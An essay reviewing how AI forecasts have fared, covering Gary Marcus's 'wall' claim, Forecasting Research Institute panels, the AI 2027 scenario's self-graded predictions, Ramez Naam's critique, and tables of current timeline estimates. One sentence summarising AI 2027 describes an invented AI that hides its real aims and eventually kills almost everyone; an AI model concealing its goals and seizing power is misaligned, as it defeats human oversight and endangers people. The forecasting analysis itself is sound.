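Gary Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022. ChatGPT came out that November and GPT-4 four months later, and in 2024 the pace of progress on Epoch's index nearly doubled. Marcus gave no date for the wall, but four and a half years of rising scores are enough to call the headline wrong. His narrower claims have done better. He argued that neural networks would stay unreliable and need help from software that follows explicit rules, and AI's best mathematical results now rely on Lean, a rule-based proof checker, to catch mistakes. He also predicted that no system would manage more than four of the ten tasks in his bet by the end of 2025. By his own count, the total was still no more than two in July 2026.

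Panels of careful forecasters have underestimated AI as well. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) brought together 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts in the field had given it 8.6%.

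One surprise is weak evidence, since events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen, but the institute's newer panel also underestimated AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both groups expected METR's 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to about 3.5 hours by the end of the year. METR announced a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

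The sceptics' claims about the wider world have held up better than their claims about AI's abilities. People still direct AI research, economic growth looks ordinary, and no robot can find its way around any ordinary cluttered home. Acemoglu's forecast of a small effect on productivity runs until 2034, and nothing has refuted it so far.

### AI 2027

Unlike most forecasts of a singularity, *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is specific enough to check year by year. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, which builds AI mainly to speed up its own research. By March 2027 its AI can do all the company's programming, and by the end of the year OpenBrain has built a superintelligence. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps racing against China with an AI that hides its real aims and eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down in time to keep control.

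Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team accepted a trade-off in which each added detail makes a story more useful to check but less likely to come true. They set the story in 2027 because, when they began writing, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo expected these events around then. By publication he already leaned towards 2028.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) is the team's own report card. It finds that the numbers moved at about 65% of the predicted pace:

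| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by the middle of the year | 74.5% |
| OpenBrain earns $18 billion a year | OpenAI earned about $20 billion |
| OpenBrain is worth $500 billion in June | OpenAI reached that in October |
| OpenBrain leads its rivals by 3 to 9 months | The top American companies were within about 2 months of each other |

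At that pace, AI would go from automated programming to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. In August 2026 the team raised its grade to between 70 and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The two grades aren't strictly comparable, because the team had dropped some older predictions, including the one AI had missed on the programming test. The team also admitted that China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, though the story had this happening by then, and that the public was paying less attention to AI than predicted, at least in the survey the team had chosen.

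In August the team also judged that the boost AI gives to AI research was well behind the story's schedule. Then METR published its findings from inside Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI is now speeding up progress as much as the story predicted it would five months later. Under their own model, this had less than a 4% chance of happening. The measure moved from well behind schedule to five months ahead in one season, which makes it a shaky basis for predicting a date, especially since the latest figure rests on METR's estimates for one company.

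The team's dates have moved about as much. During 2025, Lifland's median date for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work went from 2031 to 2035. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the forecast date for the automation of programming more than a year earlier, and METR's report brought the other dates forward too. It is sensible to revise a forecast when the evidence changes, but these dates will probably change again.

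Ramez Naam objects that such grades rest on benchmarks, which overstate what AI can do in real research. He notes that *AI 2027* implied AI would manage 11-hour programming tasks at 80% success by July 2026. He estimates from ECI scores that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, would reach about that length, so by this measure the forecast was only about two months too early. But in July, OpenAI's agents were 80% reliable only on research tasks of about 15 minutes. If the forecast was meant to describe real work, the task length it gave was 44 times too long.

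In November Naam added a figure from Google, where the equivalent is about nine minutes. He calculates that estimates based on ECI scores are 33 times too long for OpenAI's work and 41 times too long for Google's. Some of this gap was expected, because someone who knows a project well might work up to ten times as fast as the newcomers whom METR times. That still leaves a three- or fourfold difference unexplained. Naam adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he "could well be next".

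### The dates on offer now

Current forecasts run from next year to the next century:

| Forecaster | Event | Median date | Forecast made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the best human ones | 2027 | November 2026 |
| Metaculus, a forecasting website | AI passes a chat test, two exams and a video game | August 2028 | July 2026 |
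| Metaculus | AI passes harder tests, including building a model car | October 2032 | July 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI beats nine in ten professionals in every desk job | 2047 | April to May 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 | April to May 2026 |
| AI Impacts, 2,778 AI researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | Late 2023 |
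| AI Impacts, the same researchers | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 2116 | Late 2023 |

Forecasts in the AI Impacts survey depended heavily on the wording of the question. If a machine could do every task better and more cheaply than people, it could presumably do every job, yet the researchers surveyed put the two events 69 years apart. In thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, the things people mean by "timelines" range from AI reaching a particular ability to everyone being dead.

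The forecasts also depend on their assumptions. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, although they want a slowdown. The institute's experts gave 2050 as the even-odds date, assuming that the event happens this century, which they thought 80% likely. Allowing for the other 20% moves that date to the late 2050s. The experts were forecasting when most of the panel will agree that such AI exists, so reluctant panellists could delay the date. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* found that this kind of question had led to an error in an earlier report, which the institute corrected.

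Most of the gap between these two groups comes from real disagreement rather than different definitions. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all office work will arrive before 2028. The institute's definition is close to that, but its experts thought there was only about a 20% chance of reaching it by 2039.

The gap might narrow if the experts answered again, because their survey closed six months before METR's report. thezvi read that report and still puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 will be tested sooner, within months. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at about 6%. The low estimate looks better, since Amodei wrote on 30 November that AI cannot yet build its successor.

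### What AI can do and what people do with it

At the end of 2024, 421 people forecast where AI would be a year later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results:

| Measure | Start | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 25% | 60% | 73% |
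| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Forecasters predicted AI test scores well but developments in the wider world badly, with some estimates too high and others too low. Half of them expected machines to outdo people at everything by 2030, but this group's forecasts were no more accurate than the rest. Accurately predicting next year's test scores is therefore little evidence that a forecaster is right about 2030.

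Over the past decade, enthusiasts have usually been roughly right about what AI would be able to do, or a year or two early, while sceptics and expert panels have expected progress to be slower than it was. Enthusiasts have usually expected changes to jobs, streets and public opinion too soon. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast for the following five years fits this pattern. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, he was broadly right, but AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years before he expected, and the wave of AI propaganda he predicted never came.

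Revenue is the main exception to this pattern, because even enthusiasts guessed too low. The pattern also fails for the early decades of AI, when Simon and Newell were far too optimistic about what AI would be able to do. Forecasts that miss their dates can still come true later, as Waymo's recent growth suggests.

This evidence comes from a few dozen predictions, many of them famous because they failed. The 421 forecasters came mostly through one group's newsletter and posts on X, and most were early in their careers and worried about AI. Kurzweil, Brooks, Marcus and the *AI 2027* team all graded their own predictions. Nearly all the recent predictions concern the same few companies and the same run of progress since 2020, so they are closer to a single test than to dozens of separate ones.
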